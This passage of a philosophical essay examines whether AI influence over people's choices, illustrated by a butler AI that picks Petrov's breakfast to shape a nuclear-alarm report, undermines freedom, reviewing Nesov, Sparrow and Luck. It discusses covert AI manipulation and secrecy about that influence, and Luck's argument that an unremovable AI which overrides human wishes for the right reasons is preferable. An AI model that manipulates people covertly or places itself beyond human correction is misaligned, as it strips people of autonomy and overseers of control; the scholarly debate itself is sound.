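| Same result whatever he wanted | No | No, if an officer who wanted to report would have done so | Yes, if it would have kept trying | Yes, if it would have made any boy grow up to keep quiet |
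| Influence without full awareness | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Circumventing his capacity to reason | No | No | Yes, if it keeps contrary evidence from him | Yes, if it keeps contrary evidence from him |
| Klenk: not aiming to reveal reasons | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it chose his teachers for their reasons |
| Kanwal and Tran: too large a change in preferences | No | No | No | Yes, unless the baseline is an equally formative upbringing |

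The standing arranger falls outside Kanwal and Tran's limits because it changes what Petrov believes about the satellites, not what he wants. They propose a separate rule that an AI must not make people's factual beliefs less accurate on average. True stories from colleagues wouldn't obviously break that rule, even if the arranger picked only ones that suited its aims.

### Whose decision it is

In *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do*, Vladimir Nesov, who writes on LessWrong, argues that your decisions would still be yours even if a superintelligence ran the whole world and so influenced everything anyone did. The laws of physics already carry out everything you do, and you still decide. Replacing physics with a superintelligence that predicts or even simulates you doesn't change the reason for your behaviour. He compares this to a compiler, which translates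 a program into machine code. The machine code may look nothing like the original program, but the program still determines what the code does.

A commenter on another post, *Agency engineering* (2022), started from the same comparison and reached a gloomier conclusion. He argued that perfect prediction is possible only in a deterministic universe, so if prediction seems to reveal that you are unfree, you were unfree all along. He and Nesov agree that the predictor makes no difference to whether people are free, but disagree about whether they were free before it arrived.

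Several readers told Nesov that the predictor does add something if it can also act. One asked how deciding your behaviour differs from deciding on interventions that will make you behave as it chooses. Another compared the superintelligence to someone boiling a kettle, who doesn't control how the heat moves through the water but does control whether it boils. A machine has the same kind of control if it can predict how your choice depends on your circumstances and select the circumstances that will produce a particular choice. A third accepted that Petrov-like choosers still decide, but said that this wasn't what he wanted from free will. If the control never fails, the ultimate cause of his actions is no longer inside him, even though the immediate cause still is.

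The kettle example doesn't refute Nesov, because it can be true both that Petrov decides to keep quiet and that the arranger determines his decision. But it does limit what Nesov's claim can reassure us about. Someone who worries that an arranger will get whatever it wants from people won't feel better knowing that those people will decide to provide it.

Nesov also considers a superintelligence that shows you a formal proof of what you will do. You can do something else, and then the proof was wrong. A reader replied that the machine would look for a proof that you would go along with even after seeing it. For some people there may be no such proof. If Petrov always does the opposite of what he is told he will do, no prediction he hears can be true. But this protects him only from a machine that tells him its prediction, and an arranger can keep its prediction secret, which is a reason to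 want the butler's forecast on the menu.

Nesov's main answer to the objections is that strong enough manipulation replaces a person. If a machine warps you into something else, the outcome doesn't show what *you* would decide, because you are no longer there to decide it. One reader asked what disappears in such cases, and whether it could come back. People who obey a cult leader seem to be absent in a similar way, yet they are still choosing to obey, and they can stop.

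In a follow-up a year later, *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, Nesov tries to define which decisions are legitimately a person's own. He considers all the lives a person might have lived, except those in which something rewrites their brain. Some of the remaining lives contain no superintelligence and no skilled swindlers. Nesov proposes using the person's decisions across all these lives, taken together, as the standard for what they would legitimately decide. This standard doesn't depend on which life actually happens, so a superintelligence can't influence it, and it also can't make the person's decisions for them.

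This standard helps describe what happens to someone whose brain a machine rewrites, but it helps less when an arranger only chooses someone's breakfast. Among the lives Petrov might have led without any arranger, he eats porridge in some and keeps quiet, and eats eggs in others and makes the report. Each decision is legitimately his, so the standard doesn't rule out a butler that picks between them by choosing his breakfast. Nesov would have to say how to combine the different lives into one verdict, and he leaves that largely to decisions the person makes within them.

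A commenter on the follow-up thought the real danger was that people might defer to the AI and never develop the skills that free will depends on, such as controlling short-term urges. Nesov replied that he was answering a different claim, that people would naturally become unnecessary for making their own decisions. The commenter's worry resembles one in *Agency engineering*, which argues that even an AI designed to do what people intend may change those intentions by changing their society. If people then approve of what the AI has done, they may be unable to tell whether it solved their problem or changed what they would accept as a solution.

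### A master who means well

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that a superintelligence would make us unfree even if it never manipulated anybody. He relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit's *republican* theory of freedom, on which being free means that nobody dominates you. One agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to track what the people affected judge to be their interests.

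Domination depends on the capacity to interfere, so a benevolent dictator who never interferes still dominates his subjects. Sparrow compares them to the pets of a kind owner, who can roam the house only as long as the owner allows it. A government can hold power without dominating its citizens if it listens to their reasons and they can check it, ultimately by overthrowing it. Sparrow thinks nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. He also doubts that a guarantee of good behaviour would help, because if the machine refrained from harming us only because it didn't want to, we would still depend on what it wanted.

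On this view, Armstrong's proposal addresses the wrong problem. A butler that ignores its influence over Petrov could start using it tomorrow, and if Petrov couldn't prevent that, the butler dominates him even while it serves him the eggs he likes. This is compatible with the earlier verdict that Frankfurt's intervener takes away none of a person's responsibility as long as the intervener does nothing, because a slave whose master happens not to interfere is dominated but can still be to blame for what he does.

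Sparrow's argument depends on how much power the machine has. An ordinary canteen computer doesn't dominate Petrov if he can complain about it and his commanding officer can unplug it, even if it sometimes manipulates him. A printed menu wouldn't protect him enough from a superintelligence that nobody could unplug, because he would know about its influence but couldn't stop it.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument proves too much, because it also implies that we should not want God to exist. God, as the philosopher Richard Swinburne conceives of him, is perfectly good, but he would dominate us as a friendly superintelligence would, since nobody could remove him from power or meet him as an equal. Luck expects many people to reject this conclusion about God, including some who don't believe in him.

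Luck concludes that we shouldn't want as much freedom as possible. He imagines a future in which humanity uses a friendly AI to make itself rich and decadent, then decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. An AI that can never act against our interests would let this happen, while one that can would stop us. Luck thinks the second AI is better even though it dominates us, and he calls the freedom it leaves us *optimal*. He compares it to the freedom of children, whose parents must be able to interfere with them to look after them properly.

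Luck doesn't dispute that the AI would dominate us, but he argues that this need not be bad if the AI would interfere only for the right reasons. He isn't particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would meet that condition. He also concedes that parents may have power over children because children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not. Sparrow's advice not to build the AI still stands for readers who share Luck's doubts.

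An AI of Luck's kind would probably serve Petrov porridge on the night of the false alarm and eggs on most other nights. It would consider its influence only when the stakes were high enough to justify interfering. The butler with the 5% weight did the same, but Luck's AI would also judge the stakes correctly. The AI in Luck's example doesn't have to deceive anyone, though, because the people whose attack it stops can see that it has stopped them. An AI that could prevent a war only by choosing somebody's breakfast might have an excuse for keeping its influence secret that night, but hardly any for keeping it secret afterwards.
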